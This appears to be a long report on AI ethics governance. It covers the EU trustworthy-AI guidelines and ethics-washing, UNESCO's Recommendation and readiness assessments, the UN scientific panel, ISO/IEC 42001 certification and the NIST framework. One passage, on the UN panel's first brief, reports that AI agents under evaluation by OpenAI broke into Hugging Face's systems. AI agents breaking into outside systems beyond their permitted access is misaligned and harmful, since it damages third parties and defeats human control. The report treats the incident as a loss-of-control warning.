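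Metzinger's most sweeping objection was that "trustworthy AI" is "conceptual nonsense", because only humans can be trustworthy. This seems too strong, since a machine can be trustworthy if trustworthiness means the ability to keep to a specified contract, as Jacovi, Miller and colleagues define it. It is harder to dismiss the practical worry behind the objection, that an unscrupulous company with good, robust AI can behave badly more effectively.

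### The charge of ethics-washing, and the replies

Metzinger's slides define "ethics-washing" as organising ethical debates in order to delay, avoid or replace regulation. Metzinger thought Europe needed binding and enforceable rules made through a full democratic process. Klöver and Fanta give some evidence of delay. The group was also supposed to advise the Commission on regulation, but it suspended that discussion in November 2018 because it feared it would not finish the guidelines on time.

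Some of the best defences of the guidelines come from their critics. Metzinger thought them better than anything China or the United States had produced, and called them an excellent first step. Klöver and Fanta, despite their critical headline, found them "remarkably concrete" compared with earlier codes, citing the instruction to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before developing it. Access Now also acknowledged the strength of the ethical framework. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reported that stakeholders had welcomed the practical nature of the guidance, though the Commission had commissioned that guidance itself.

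The vague wording may also be the result of compromise. In *How empty is Trustworthy AI?*, Christiaens describes the guidelines as an attempt to find common ground among the AI industry, ethicists and regulators. Fifty-two people who disagree about what to prohibit can often still agree on a sentence that leaves the question open. The accounts from inside the group show who wanted certain words removed, but not whether the aim was to delay legislation.

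If the guidelines were meant to replace regulation permanently, they failed, because the EU's AI Act became law in August 2024. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Act includes the seven requirements as non-binding guiding principles. Without the guidelines, however, the law might have come sooner or looked different.

Critics also disagree about what should follow from the charge. Van Maanen (2022) explains in *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics* that some academics want to replace ethics with other ways to restrain technology companies, while others warn against rejecting ethics because it has been misused. Metzinger is in the second group. The same slides include a proposal to spend 12.5% of "the investment" on a European ethics hub and a network across the continent's universities, so Metzinger, a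 professor of philosophy, also had some interest in the outcome.

### What practitioners report

To learn how people in companies deal with the guidelines' seven requirements, McCormack and colleagues held structured one-hour interviews with 15 professionals in Ireland and the United Kingdom. They found the participants through their own professional networks. All 15 worked for organisations that already used AI in their core business, ranging in size from under 50 staff to over 100,000. Most worked in data analysis, IT or cybersecurity, and the others in fields such as marketing, product design and customer support. The researchers grouped the answers largely by the seven requirements and then compared them with the academic literature.

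| Concern | Participants who raised it (of 15) |
|---|---|
| Explaining what AI models do is a key challenge | 13 |
| Companies rush to introduce AI without properly considering the risks | 13 |
| Standards specific to trustworthy AI are lacking | 11 |
| Compliance relies too much on good faith and assumptions | 11 |
| Tools for assessing AI are lacking | 8 |
| Nobody tests systematically for bias | 6 |
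| Fairness conflicts with profit | 6 |

Where bias testing happened, it was usually informal and depended on someone taking a personal interest. Some participants had noticed bias but felt unable to act, because managers had dismissed such concerns before or seemed likely to. A senior data analyst described how the trade-off is made in sectors like finance and insurance. Analysts present several versions of a model, which differ mainly in the customer information they use, and senior leaders choose one with profit as their main motive. The checklist would allow an employer to choose between the two CV-screening options in the same way.

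Departments often saw compliance as paperwork that some other department should do. Bonuses could depend on obtaining a certificate, which gave staff a reason to do the minimum or even to lie. Participants also had doubts about outside auditors. They described auditors discussing their findings with a company before writing the official report, for example when certifying information security. Only two of the 15 participants mentioned financial pressure on auditors to approve, so their accounts are a warning but don't show how common the practice is. Still, if paid auditors may be tempted to go easy on a company, employees filling in its self-assessment are likely to be at least as tempted.

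Two participants said that transparency helped senior leaders trust AI systems and accept their results quickly, and another described the explanation methods SHAP and LIME being used to win over management. At one company, staff could see explanations of a model, but the model's users could not.

The study's 15 participants came from the researchers' own networks, so the counts don't represent percentages of the industry, and someone who did not raise a concern may not have thought of it. None was a machine-learning engineer, who might have known of tests that colleagues in marketing had never heard of. The study also did not examine whether companies that use ALTAI do better than those that don't. It is most convincing on the pressures inside companies, which participants in quite different jobs described in similar terms.

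Di Scala, Lathouwers and van Bekkum (2025), in *Bridging the AI Trustworthiness Gap between Functions and Norms*, look for the cause in the difference between the language of rules and the language of engineering. Their position paper, from the Dutch research organisation TNO, includes no interviews or experiments of its own. It draws on earlier research into the EU's data protection law, in which developers struggled to relate legal requirements to technical work. Di Scala and colleagues expect the same difficulty with trustworthy AI. ALTAI has a glossary, but they find its definitions too loose to rule out different readings.

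Their remedy is a shared vocabulary that a computer can process. A developer would describe each component of a system by its function, such as ranking items or predicting labels, and by its inputs and outputs. The vocabulary would link each function to the requirements it supports or endangers. In their example, a component that recommends products may improve robustness by giving consistent results, but worsen bias by favouring items that are already popular. They have only an initial design, which they still have to formalise and test on real systems, and they do not want its output to be treated as approval of a system.

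This could help a developer who does not know where to start. For the CV-screening tool, it might flag that ranking applicants can affect fairness. The company would still have to decide whether to invite 40% of each group or everyone who is qualified, and judging by the data analyst's account, it may decide on other grounds.

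## UNESCO's recommendation, country readiness assessments and the United Nations panel

In November 2021, 193 states adopted UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, a voluntary text that UNESCO (2021) presented as the first global standard on the ethics of AI. That is about four times the number of adherents to the OECD AI Principles, and the 193 include most of the world's poorer countries, which had little part in the OECD's text. UNESCO has since published two tools to accompany the Recommendation, one for assessing a country's preparedness and one for assessing a single AI system. In 2025 the UN General Assembly separately set up a scientific panel on AI and a forum where governments discuss how to govern it.

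### Values, principles and policy areas

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) is based on four values: human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity and inclusiveness, and peaceful, just and interconnected societies. Ten principles make these values more concrete. Five are the familiar principles of safety, fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability. The others are proportionality (using AI only where it suits a legitimate aim), sustainability, human oversight, public awareness, and governance that involves many groups and adapts as the technology changes.

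More than half of UNESCO's recommendation is advice to governments on eleven policy areas: impact assessment, governance, data, development and international cooperation, the environment, gender, culture, education and research, communication and information, the economy and labour, and health.

The advice can be specific. For example, a welfare ministry that uses an AI system to flag benefit claims that look fraudulent should tell claimants that an algorithm informed the decision, give them the reasons for it, and let them put their case to a designated official who can correct it. Oversight authorities should also monitor the system's social and economic effects. The OECD Recommendation, by comparison, provides for an explanation only "where feasible and useful".

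UNESCO's members also ruled out some uses of AI, which the EU's expert group had failed to do with its "red lines". Under the Recommendation, nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, and as a rule people should not leave life-and-death decisions to it. All members, including governments that run large surveillance programmes, adopted the text. Agreement was easier because members apply it "on a voluntary basis".

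### Drafting and reporting

UNESCO's members acknowledge in the preamble that low- and middle-income countries "have been underrepresented in the AI ethics debate". According to UNESCO's *Final Report of the Rapporteur* (2021), only 48 member states, about a quarter of the membership, commented on the draft. Others may have been content with it or may have had no official with the time to study it.

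UNESCO's constitution obliges members to report on how they have acted on its recommendations, and UNESCO (2021) announced that this one provides for regular progress reports. However, the Recommendation's chapter on monitoring sets no dates and leaves each state to evaluate its own policies according to its "specific conditions". The Recommendation also provides no penalty for a late or overly favourable report.

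In the same chapter, UNESCO offers to develop a method for measuring how well AI ethics policies work, both before and after governments introduce them. The whole field lacks this kind of evidence, and the two tools that UNESCO launched in December 2022 do not provide it.

### How a readiness assessment works

The first tool, UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023), is a long questionnaire about a country's laws, institutions and resources. More than 20 outside experts helped UNESCO's staff to write it. It combines statistics with open questions in five dimensions:

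| Dimension | A statistic | An open question |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | Score on a cybersecurity index | Does any law provide a remedy for harm caused by AI? |
| Social and cultural | Gender gap in internet use | Is there a policy on AI's environmental impact? |
| Scientific and educational | Research spending as a share of GDP | Is there an education strategy that covers AI? |
| Economic | High-tech exports as a share of trade | Is there a plan to retrain workers who lose out to automation? |
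| Technical | Share of people with electricity | Does the country help to write AI standards? |

Countries can adapt the procedure, but UNESCO's model has seven steps:

1. UNESCO chooses a country after consulting its field offices or receiving a request from the government.
2. It secures the support of senior politicians and forms a national team from ministries, universities, civil society, companies and its own staff.
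3. A local consultant may coordinate the team and put its answers together.
4. At a launch event, UNESCO trains the team and they agree on a plan.
5. A mid-term workshop deals with missing information, which senior officials may have to help the team obtain.
6. At a final workshop, the team presents a draft report to a wider group for comment.
7. UNESCO publishes the report with a roadmap, which recommends the institutions that the country should create or strengthen.

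The government can later have the assessment repeated to see whether it has made progress. PMCG's *AI Readiness Assessment in Ukraine* describes the launch event the consultancy held with UNESCO in Kyiv.

The best questions go beyond whether a document exists. If a country has an AI strategy, the team also has to find out whether the strategy has a budget, a detailed plan and a body in charge, and whether anyone has assessed its effectiveness. Another question is whether courts or regulators can demand information about the inner workings of an AI system, which would matter a good deal to someone who had lost their benefits.

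Many of the statistics have little to do with ethics. Broadband speed and high-tech exports affect whether a country can build AI, but a rich country could do well on both while giving benefit claimants no way to appeal. The indicators on trust in AI come from opinion polls, which measure only attitudes. Some of the sources are also weak. The cybersecurity score comes from Comparitech, a website that reviews consumer software. For questions about policy, UNESCO refers teams to the OECD's database, which relies on what governments report about themselves.

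The process falls between self-assessment and verification. The ministry responsible for AI is on the team, and UNESCO's guide is inconsistent about who is in charge. Its main text assigns the assessment to an independent consultant or research organisation, but its annex puts the national team in the lead. Still, outsiders take part and UNESCO publishes the result, whereas a company that completes the EU's checklist can keep its answers private.

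UNESCO does not rank countries. This probably makes ministries more willing to admit weaknesses, though it also spares them the embarrassment of coming last.

### A separate tool for single systems

UNESCO's second tool, the *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023), is meant to show whether a particular AI system, such as the welfare ministry's fraud detector, is any good, which even a good country report would not show. It consists of questions designed mainly for officials who buy AI systems to work through before a purchase. The timing is sensible because a supplier that wants the contract has a reason to answer, and the ministry can still decide not to buy. But an official without technical support will have to accept many of the answers without being able to check them.

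The Recommendation is more ambitious than a questionnaire for buyers because it calls for outside review and public participation. It also says developers should test any system that might endanger human rights, in real-world conditions if necessary, before they put it on the market.

Governments decide separately whether to use the tool. UNESCO plans to introduce it at the final workshop of a readiness assessment, where the national team discusses adopting it. The European Commission is paying for a project to pilot both tools in 18 countries, according to UNESCO (2025).

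UNESCO also tries to reach companies directly through its AI Company Data Initiative, which lets them compare their governance with the Recommendation and report on that governance to investors. Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report* shows that the reported share of companies with AI training depends heavily on how the question is worded. In the report it summarises, 31% of companies claimed to have AI training programmes, but only 12% offered structured training with comprehensive coverage.

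### What the assessments found

In 2024, UNESCO was helping 60 member states incorporate the Recommendation into their laws and policies. By November 2025, it was carrying out readiness assessments in more than 70 countries. The second figure includes unfinished assessments, so it does not show how many countries have a report or have acted on one.

Donors pay for much of this work. UNESCO's November 2025 account lists projects covering 15 countries with money from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, 24 from Japan and 18 from the European Commission, for a total of 57 countries if none appears twice. Carrying out a roadmap also needs funding, and will usually cost far more than writing it.

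The same account gives examples of what the assessments found:

| Country | Finding |
|---|---|
| Chile | Ministries struggled to coordinate on data, and there was no policy on AI and the environment |
| Senegal | Women made up fewer than 30% of students in science and technology |
| South Africa | 15% of people had basic digital skills, against a global average of about 44% |
| Indonesia | Research spending was 0.2% of GDP |
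| Kenya | Internet connectivity was 17% in rural areas and 44% in towns |

Most of these facts are about development and would matter even if AI did not exist. UNESCO was writing for a UN commission on science and technology, so it may have left out findings about rights and remedies. But the lack of skills and data also affects how well AI works. In Senegal, farming tools trained only on data from urban, French-speaking regions failed in rural areas and in local languages. A rule against discrimination would not fix that unless someone also collected better data.

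India's report is one of the most thorough. UNESCO and the Indian technology ministry launched it in February 2026, after eighteen months of work and consultations with more than 600 people and organisations, according to CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment at India AI Impact Summit*. According to the report, India has about 16% of the world's AI talent but needs stronger legal frameworks, better coordination between national and regional authorities, and measures to keep AI from increasing inequality. The recommendations cover governance, datasets, public trust and training. CADE mentions no law, budget or new body in response, though ten months would be quick for a law.

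El Salvador's report was more favourable. According to Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador*, the report praised the country's data protection and cybersecurity laws. A national AI strategy for 2026 takes up the authorities' priorities, which include reducing unequal access to technology and making sure that rural communities benefit.

That strategy is a clearer result than anything CADE reports for India, but it is hard to attribute to the assessment. El Salvador already had a national AI agency, which helped UNESCO produce the report and might have written a strategy anyway. The country also uses AI for health diagnostics and automated legal processes, but Digital Watch reports no finding on whether people can challenge the outcomes of those legal processes.

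Chile has gone further, with a national AI policy and an AI bill that UNESCO has publicised as "following" its work. Unlike a strategy, a bill can create duties that courts enforce, but "following" may mean only that the bill came later.

### When AI arrives before the preparations

The UN Development Programme (UNDP) runs country assessments separate from UNESCO's. UNDP's *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (July 2026) draws on 26 of them, completed between 2024 and 2026. It argues that readiness means something different once a country has begun to adopt AI and the technology is entering government through purchases, suppliers' platforms and infrastructure choices. At that stage, an assessment is most useful for identifying emerging risks and dependencies, and what the government needs to steer adoption.

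UNESCO's second tool is an assessment designed for buyers of AI systems, so it can miss systems that nobody decided to buy. The welfare ministry might receive its fraud detector as an update to software it already uses, in which case nobody would have carried out the assessment.

UNDP worked where governments asked for help and where its own programmes had priorities, so the 26 countries are not a representative sample. The study does not rank the countries or combine their results into a score. It can identify recurring problems, but not how common they are worldwide.

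### Who writes the rules

The Igarapé Institute, a Brazilian think tank, has measured which countries produce AI policy. For its *Governance Gaps* (2025), researchers built a database of 734 laws, strategies, recommendations and other initiatives from governments, companies and non-profit organisations, covering 2011 to 2024.

| Region | Initiatives |
|---|---|
| Europe and Central Asia | 299 |
| North America | 147 |
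| East Asia and the Pacific | 129 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 45 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 35 |
| South Asia | 26 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 15 |
| Several regions | 38 |

The United States accounts for 131 of the 734 initiatives, almost nine times as many as all of sub-Saharan Africa. Only 24 of the 734, about 3%, are laws or binding agreements. The researchers found only three comprehensive AI laws in force by January 2025, in the EU, China and Peru, and Peru's is mainly about economic growth.

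According to the study, poorer countries have been catching up, with the Global South's share of initiatives rising from 20% in 2017 to 38% in 2024. However, the study's definition of the Global South includes China, which has 27 initiatives, and rich Gulf states such as the United Arab Emirates. The number of initiatives in Sub-Saharan Africa grew by 300% between the late 2010s and the early 2020s, from three to about twelve.

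Like earlier counts of AI principles, the database is limited because one law can matter more than a hundred recommendations. Igarapé also acknowledges that some countries publish less about their policies than others, which would make them look less active than they are. These problems affect the exact numbers more than the overall pattern, since missing documents alone cannot explain a difference of 299 to 15.

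Countries that write few rules tend to import their AI. UNESCO's Recommendation partly addresses this by saying that developers from countries with ethical standards should follow them when they sell systems in countries without any. If they do, a claimant in a country with no AI policy gets some protection, but the claimant's own government had no say in the rules. The Recommendation also encourages governments to pay for poorer countries to attend international discussions, which would help only if those countries have experts to send.

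### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created two bodies to make participation more equal. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts from every region, who serve in a personal capacity and are independent of any government, company or institution. Its co-chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting for all 193 UN member states, along with companies, academics and civil society.

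The panel published a 59-page preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists the report's seven subjects, which include the science of AI, jobs, security, human rights, child safety and governance. The report describes a dilemma for governments, which need evidence to regulate well but may miss their chance if they wait until it is conclusive. According to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*, the panel also warned that the benefits of AI would remain unequal unless governments invested in infrastructure and skills.

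In September, the panel released its first brief on a single topic. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises it. The brief examines an incident that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel concluded that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked, and that stopping this incident did not guarantee control over more capable agents. The panel examined the incident within a few months, which is fast for an international scientific body.

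The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, and the panel presented its report there. According to Fudan University, the next session will be in New York in May 2027. In remarks published by the United Nations (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres promised proposals to help countries build the capacity to deal with AI. These proposals could matter more to Senegal or Kenya than another set of principles, depending on how much money comes with them.

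Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can compel anyone to act. UN India's *AI explained* describes the panel's role as "scientific rather than regulatory", so it can describe what went wrong at OpenAI but cannot order the company to change its tests. Every country can speak at the Dialogue, but governments would still have to pass anything they agree on there into law at home or negotiate a treaty.

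The panel's influence depends on whether governments believe it. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, a former AI negotiator for a bloc of 134 developing countries, compares the panel with the scientific bodies on climate and biodiversity. Such bodies can prompt collective action if they balance scientific independence with political legitimacy, and they lose authority if they don't.

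In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that the panel made a political choice by defining AI without mentioning the people who develop and train it. Salvaggio notes that the panel's report elsewhere attributes harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment. The concern is reasonable, but a law that borrowed the panel's definition could still impose duties on developers in its other articles.

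### The United States, China and UNESCO's finances

Two countries, presumably the United States and China, hold roughly 90% of the computing power behind the world's leading AI systems, according to The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026). They disagree about the UN's role. Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. China favours a leading role for the UN, and in July 2025 it proposed a new World AI Cooperation Organization. Without American cooperation, the Dialogue can still help other countries coordinate, but it has little influence over the companies that build most of the leading models.

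The United States was not a member of UNESCO when the member states adopted the Recommendation in 2021. It rejoined in 2023, which would explain why ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) counts 194 states as committed to the Recommendation rather than 193. In July 2025 the United States announced that it would leave again at the end of 2026.

The departure changes little in law, since the Recommendation is voluntary and never bound American companies. The effect on UNESCO's work is harder to predict. Digital Watch's *UNESCO Executive Board* describes significant financial pressures at the board's 222nd session. The readiness assessments are partly protected because Japan, the European Commission and a private foundation fund many of them, but UNESCO still needs its own staff to train the national teams and follow up on the roadmaps. The United States, home to most leading AI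 companies, will also have no vote if members decide to revise the Recommendation.

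## ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and certification

ISO/IEC 42001, published by ISO and IEC in December 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. Like the EU and UNESCO checklists, it is voluntary, but an organisation can also hire an outside auditor to certify that it meets the standard. ISO/IEC 42001 is modelled on ISO 9001 for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security. All three are management-system standards, which set requirements for an organisation's processes, not for how well its products perform.

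Standardising processes rather than values avoids a dispute that international bodies could hardly settle. In *Global Challenges in the Standardization of Ethics for Trustworthy AI*, Lewis, Hogan and colleagues (2020) expected attempts to standardise values to run into differences between the world's moral traditions. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to assess its risks, but *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) points out that the standard leaves the definition of unacceptable risk to context, contracts or the law.

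### From the scope to the internal audit

Suppose a company sells software that looks for lung cancer in chest X-rays. To meet the standard, it would go through roughly six steps:

1. It defines the scope, meaning the products and activities that its AI management system covers, and its own role, such as developer or user of AI.
2. Its senior managers adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities.
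3. It assesses the risks, for instance that the software misses tumours, and decides what to do about each. Because mistakes could seriously harm patients, it also assesses the software's impact on them.
4. It chooses controls, which are safeguards such as checks on training data or monitoring for bias. An annex lists 38 of them. In a "statement of applicability", the company declares which ones it uses and why it leaves out the others.
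5. It puts the controls into operation and keeps records.
6. It audits itself, managers review the results, and the company corrects what went wrong before the cycle starts again.

A separate document, ISO/IEC 42005, explains how to assess the impact of a single AI system. It is only guidance, and *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) notes that nobody can be certified for following it.

Companies can reuse much of their existing management systems when they adopt ISO/IEC 42001. *TVS Sidekick* (2025) describes how the supply-chain company TVS SCS UK applied the standard to its AI assistant. The company first compared the requirements with its existing systems for areas such as information security and quality. It then aligned its data and cybersecurity procedures with the standard and defined measures for monitoring the assistant.

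### The outside audit

*Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation body, NABCB, reproduces the rules for the outside audit. The audit has two stages. In the first, auditors study the company's documents and judge whether it is ready. In the second, they interview staff, watch processes and examine records to check whether the management system works and whether the company follows "its own policies, objectives and procedures".

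If the auditors find a major fault, the company must correct it before it can be certified, while a minor fault requires only an acceptable plan to correct it. Someone who did not take part in the audit makes the final decision on certification. The certificate lasts three years, with a smaller surveillance audit at least once a year and a full audit before renewal. The certifier must suspend the certificate if the company persistently or seriously fails to meet the requirements, or refuses these audits.

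Auditors see only a sample of the evidence and have to state this in their report. The company can also ask to withhold confidential material such as source code or raw data. If the certifier decides it can't do an adequate audit without that material, the audit does not go ahead until the company grants access. The report goes to the company and is normally confidential, so a hospital thinking of buying the X-ray software sees the certificate but not the faults the auditors found.

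The audit does not establish that the company obeys the law either. NABCB's checklist includes a note that the audit "is not a legal compliance audit". In Europe, a certificate gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. European bodies are drafting their own standards for the Act, including one on quality management.

### Who checks the auditors

Certification bodies sell audits for ISO/IEC 42001, and national accreditation bodies check the certification bodies. BSI (2026), a British certifier, announced in March that it had become the first to hold accreditation for the standard from all three of the American, British and Dutch accreditation bodies.

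Since July 2025, the standard ISO/IEC 42006 has set AI-specific requirements for certifiers, in addition to the general rules for certifying management systems. Each auditor needs at least four years' experience in information technology or data protection and at least one year with AI systems, as well as training and previous audit experience. A certifier may not sell its client advice on AI management, carry out the client's internal audits or recommend specific solutions. The audit team must be able to trace signs of serious harm back to the part of the management system that failed.

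One year of experience with AI is not much for an auditor judging cancer-detection software. To compensate, the standard requires the team as a whole to know the technical field, and auditors can bring in outside experts. But until the end of 2027, a lead auditor can qualify through information security audits instead of AI audits, presumably because few people have done enough AI audits yet.

Certifiers sold certificates for about nineteen months before ISO/IEC 42006 existed. Tesseract Academy's *The Only Public Crosswalk to ISO 42001 Names Zero of Its Controls* (2026) explains that accreditation bodies had to judge certifiers by more general requirements until then. A buyer would need to know the dates to tell how closely anyone had checked the certifier, though the gap does not make the early certificates worthless.

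Buyers may struggle to check a certifier's accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001. Tesseract Academy, a consultancy that sells checks on suppliers' claims, searched the British accreditation body's public register nine months after BSI had announced its British accreditation, and found no mention of the standard. The global database of certificates, CertSearch, does not let users list certificates by certifier. The consultancy advises buyers to request the certificate number, the date of the certifier's accreditation and the statement of applicability. The statement is particularly useful because it shows which of the standard's 38 controls the company left out, and the certificate does not.

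### A sound process and a poor product

A certified company can still sell a system that performs badly. Suppose the X-ray company's policy is that its software must find at least 90% of cancers in a yearly test. The test uses 1,000 X-rays that show cancer, 900 from modern machines and 100 from older ones:

| Machine | X-rays showing cancer | Cancers found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern | 900 | 855 | 95% |
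| Older | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Total | 1,000 | 915 | 91.5% |

The software passes. The company records the result, its managers review it, and the auditor confirms that everyone followed the policy. But in a hospital that has only older machines, the software would miss about 40% of cancers.

A good auditor might notice the problem, because the company should have considered such hospitals when it assessed the risks. But ISO/IEC 42001 does not set a minimum detection rate, so the company could identify the weakness, formally accept the risk and keep its certificate. *CORTEX* (2025) notes that the standard offers no way to score the risk of an individual system, and *CEDAR-42001* (2026) notes that it does not certify the safety of a system in use.

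Other methods start from the product. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes a catalogue of questions from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, which an assessor uses to examine the technical properties of one AI application. An assessor who examined the X-ray software this way would be more likely to find the difference between machines, provided the test data came from both.

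The process is still useful, because a company that never tests its software will not discover the problem, and one that keeps records can find out later what went wrong. But customers may mistake the certificate for a judgement on the product. To prevent this, the rules require the certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, and forbid companies to imply that the certifier has approved a product.

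Marketing can blur the distinction. IAS, which measures digital advertising, announced that its expanded certification demonstrates that its use of AI is "safe, responsible and transparent". *Among the Giants* (2026), a press release from the Malaysian technology company Aventra Group, promised that certification would let clients "entirely bypass" supplier reviews that can take months. A hospital that relied on this promise would skip the review that might have revealed the problem with older machines.

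### How many certificates, and what they change

Few organisations hold ISO/IEC 42001 certification. ISMS.online, which sells compliance software, put the number at fewer than 500 in early 2026. The training company NovelVista estimates about 350, and Aventra Group claimed in October to be one of fewer than 400 certified organisations. These companies benefit from making the certificate look rare, so the figures are only a rough guide.

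Certificates for the older standards are far more common. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) lists 1,474,118 for ISO 9001 and 96,709 for ISO/IEC 27001, but ISO/IEC 42001 is not among the 16 standards it covers. The survey takes its data from the CertSearch database. Certifiers do not have to use CertSearch, according to the German accreditation body DAkkS, so counts based on it may be too low.

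There is little evidence of what the certificate changes. Bureau Veritas promises "fewer operational incidents", but it sells certification. *CORTEX* cites some early research suggesting that adopting the standard can improve how organisations govern AI. This benefit is plausible, but it again concerns process.

Evidence of a management standard's wider effects can take decades to appear. ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, is thirty years old. *ISO 14001 and greenhouse gas emissions* (2026), from the Estonian standards body EVS, reports that until now there was no clear evidence of its effect on national emissions intensity. Preliminary Canadian research associates a 1% increase in certificates with a 0.14% reduction in greenhouse gas emissions per unit of GDP. This is a correlation, and countries where more companies seek certification may also be tightening their environmental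 laws.

### The NIST framework

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, covers many of the same topics as ISO/IEC 42001 but offers no certification. Congress ordered it in a 2020 law. The United States Studies Centre describes it as part of an American effort to promote trustworthy AI through voluntary standards that other countries can adopt.

The framework has four functions, which the X-ray company might apply like this:

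- **Govern:** decide who is responsible for the software and what level of risk the company will tolerate.
- **Map:** find out where hospitals will use the software, on which patients and with which machines.
- **Measure:** test it under those conditions and track its errors.
- **Manage:** decide which problems to deal with first, fix them or withdraw the software, and plan for incidents.

The NIST framework's functions divide into 72 more specific outcomes. A company that carried out the "map" and "measure" functions thoroughly would probably discover the problem with older machines. But a company can also claim to follow the framework after doing very little, because nobody audits compliance and there is no certificate to withdraw.

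Organisations can combine ISO/IEC 42001 with the NIST framework. *Operationalizing Regulations into Code* (2026), which proposes a method for choosing language models for programming, uses the ISO standard to judge the company behind a model and NIST's material to measure the model's robustness and security. NIST also publishes a table that links its framework to the standard. Tesseract Academy complains that none of the table's 281 links leads to one of the standard's 38 controls, and that NIST based the table on the standard's final draft. The first complaint is less serious than it sounds, because most of the links lead to guidance numbered to match the controls, so a reader can usually work out which control applies.

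The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework. In August 2026, *Operationalizing Regulations into Code* still used version 1.0 and a supplement on generative AI that covers risks such as invented facts and leaks of confidential information.

### A proposal to certify outcomes

Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, want certificates to show what AI systems do for people once they are in use. They distinguish responsible AI, which is a matter of a company's internal process, from trustworthy AI, whose results someone independent can verify. In their view, three failures keep the first from leading to the second:

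1. **Buyers can't tell good systems from imitations.** A careful company and a careless one make the same promises, so buyers discount both and the careful company earns nothing extra. In a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, 73% agreed that better practices make financial success more likely, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.
2. **Tests examine models and their outputs.** A benchmark score does not show how a system affects people in a particular workplace, or how it performs a year later.
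3. **Measurement concentrates on avoiding harm.** A system can satisfy every framework and still do nobody any good.

To support this, Papakonstantinou and colleagues rated ten instruments as strong, partial or none on several dimensions. Three of the dimensions matter most for their argument:

| Instrument | Evidence of impact | Assurance | Signal to the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation and tools | Partial | Partial | None |
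| OECD Principles and company guidance | Partial | Partial | None |
| NIST framework | Partial | Partial | None |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Partial | Strong | Partial |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | None | Strong | None |
| HELM Safety (model benchmark) | None | Partial | None |
| Canada's assessment tool for government algorithms | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| IEEE CertifAIEd (certification scheme) | Partial | Strong | Partial |
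| Digital Trust Label (Swiss consumer label) | Partial | Strong | Strong |
| Companies' own toolkits | Partial | None | None |

The rating for ISO/IEC 42001 partly fits the X-ray example, since the audit is real but provides little information about patients. The rating of "none" for its market signal is harder to accept because IAS and Aventra Group advertise their certificates to customers. The certificate does send a signal, but buyers may infer too much from it.

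Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose independent certification in tiers. The lowest tier would rely on evidence that many companies already collect, such as test results and incident records. Higher tiers would require stronger proof that the system benefits people. They take the idea of tiers partly from LEED, which certifies green buildings at four levels. They also use SOC 2 as a model, a voluntary security audit that became almost compulsory because large customers insisted on it. They point to a Connecticut law of June 2026 that creates a pilot programme for independent organisations to verify AI systems.

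The Digital Trust Council, which published the paper, promotes this kind of certification and so has an interest in the conclusion. The paper also gives August 2026 as the expected start date for the EU's duties on monitoring high-risk systems and reporting serious incidents, but the EU has since postponed its high-risk rules to December 2027 at the earliest. If anything, the delay strengthens the argument that certification could be useful while legislation catches up.

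### Paying the auditor and measuring the benefit

Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company chooses its certifier, pays the fees and can object to individual auditors. The certifier has to show that commercial pressure does not affect its judgement, but it loses a customer if a disappointed company goes elsewhere. Some of the professionals McCormack and colleagues interviewed had already described this pressure on auditors. Tiered certification could make the pressure worse by giving companies a reason to look for the certifier most likely to award a high tier.

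Papakonstantinou and colleagues want certifiers to have no conflicts of interest and to be overseen in the public interest. They also want regular checks that different certifiers reach similar results. They do not specify who would pay. If a public body assigned the auditors and paid them from a common fund, companies would have less influence over them, but it might be hard to persuade companies to contribute if the scheme were voluntary.

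Measuring benefit is probably the hardest part. Papakonstantinou and colleagues respond to doubts about feasibility by arguing that most of the evidence already exists and mainly needs standardising. Earlier in the paper, however, they find no mature and widely adopted way to measure whether AI systems benefit the people they serve. These two claims are compatible only for the lowest tier, which uses existing test results and records.

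For the X-ray software, the benefit that matters to patients is earlier treatment and fewer deaths. To show it, researchers would have to compare hospitals that use the software with similar ones that don't, perhaps for years, and the company might replace the software in the meantime. A measure that is quicker to collect, such as the number of X-rays a doctor reads in an hour, could improve while patients did worse. Papakonstantinou and colleagues want the people affected to help define what counts as a benefit, which is reasonable, though patients and hospital managers may choose different measures.

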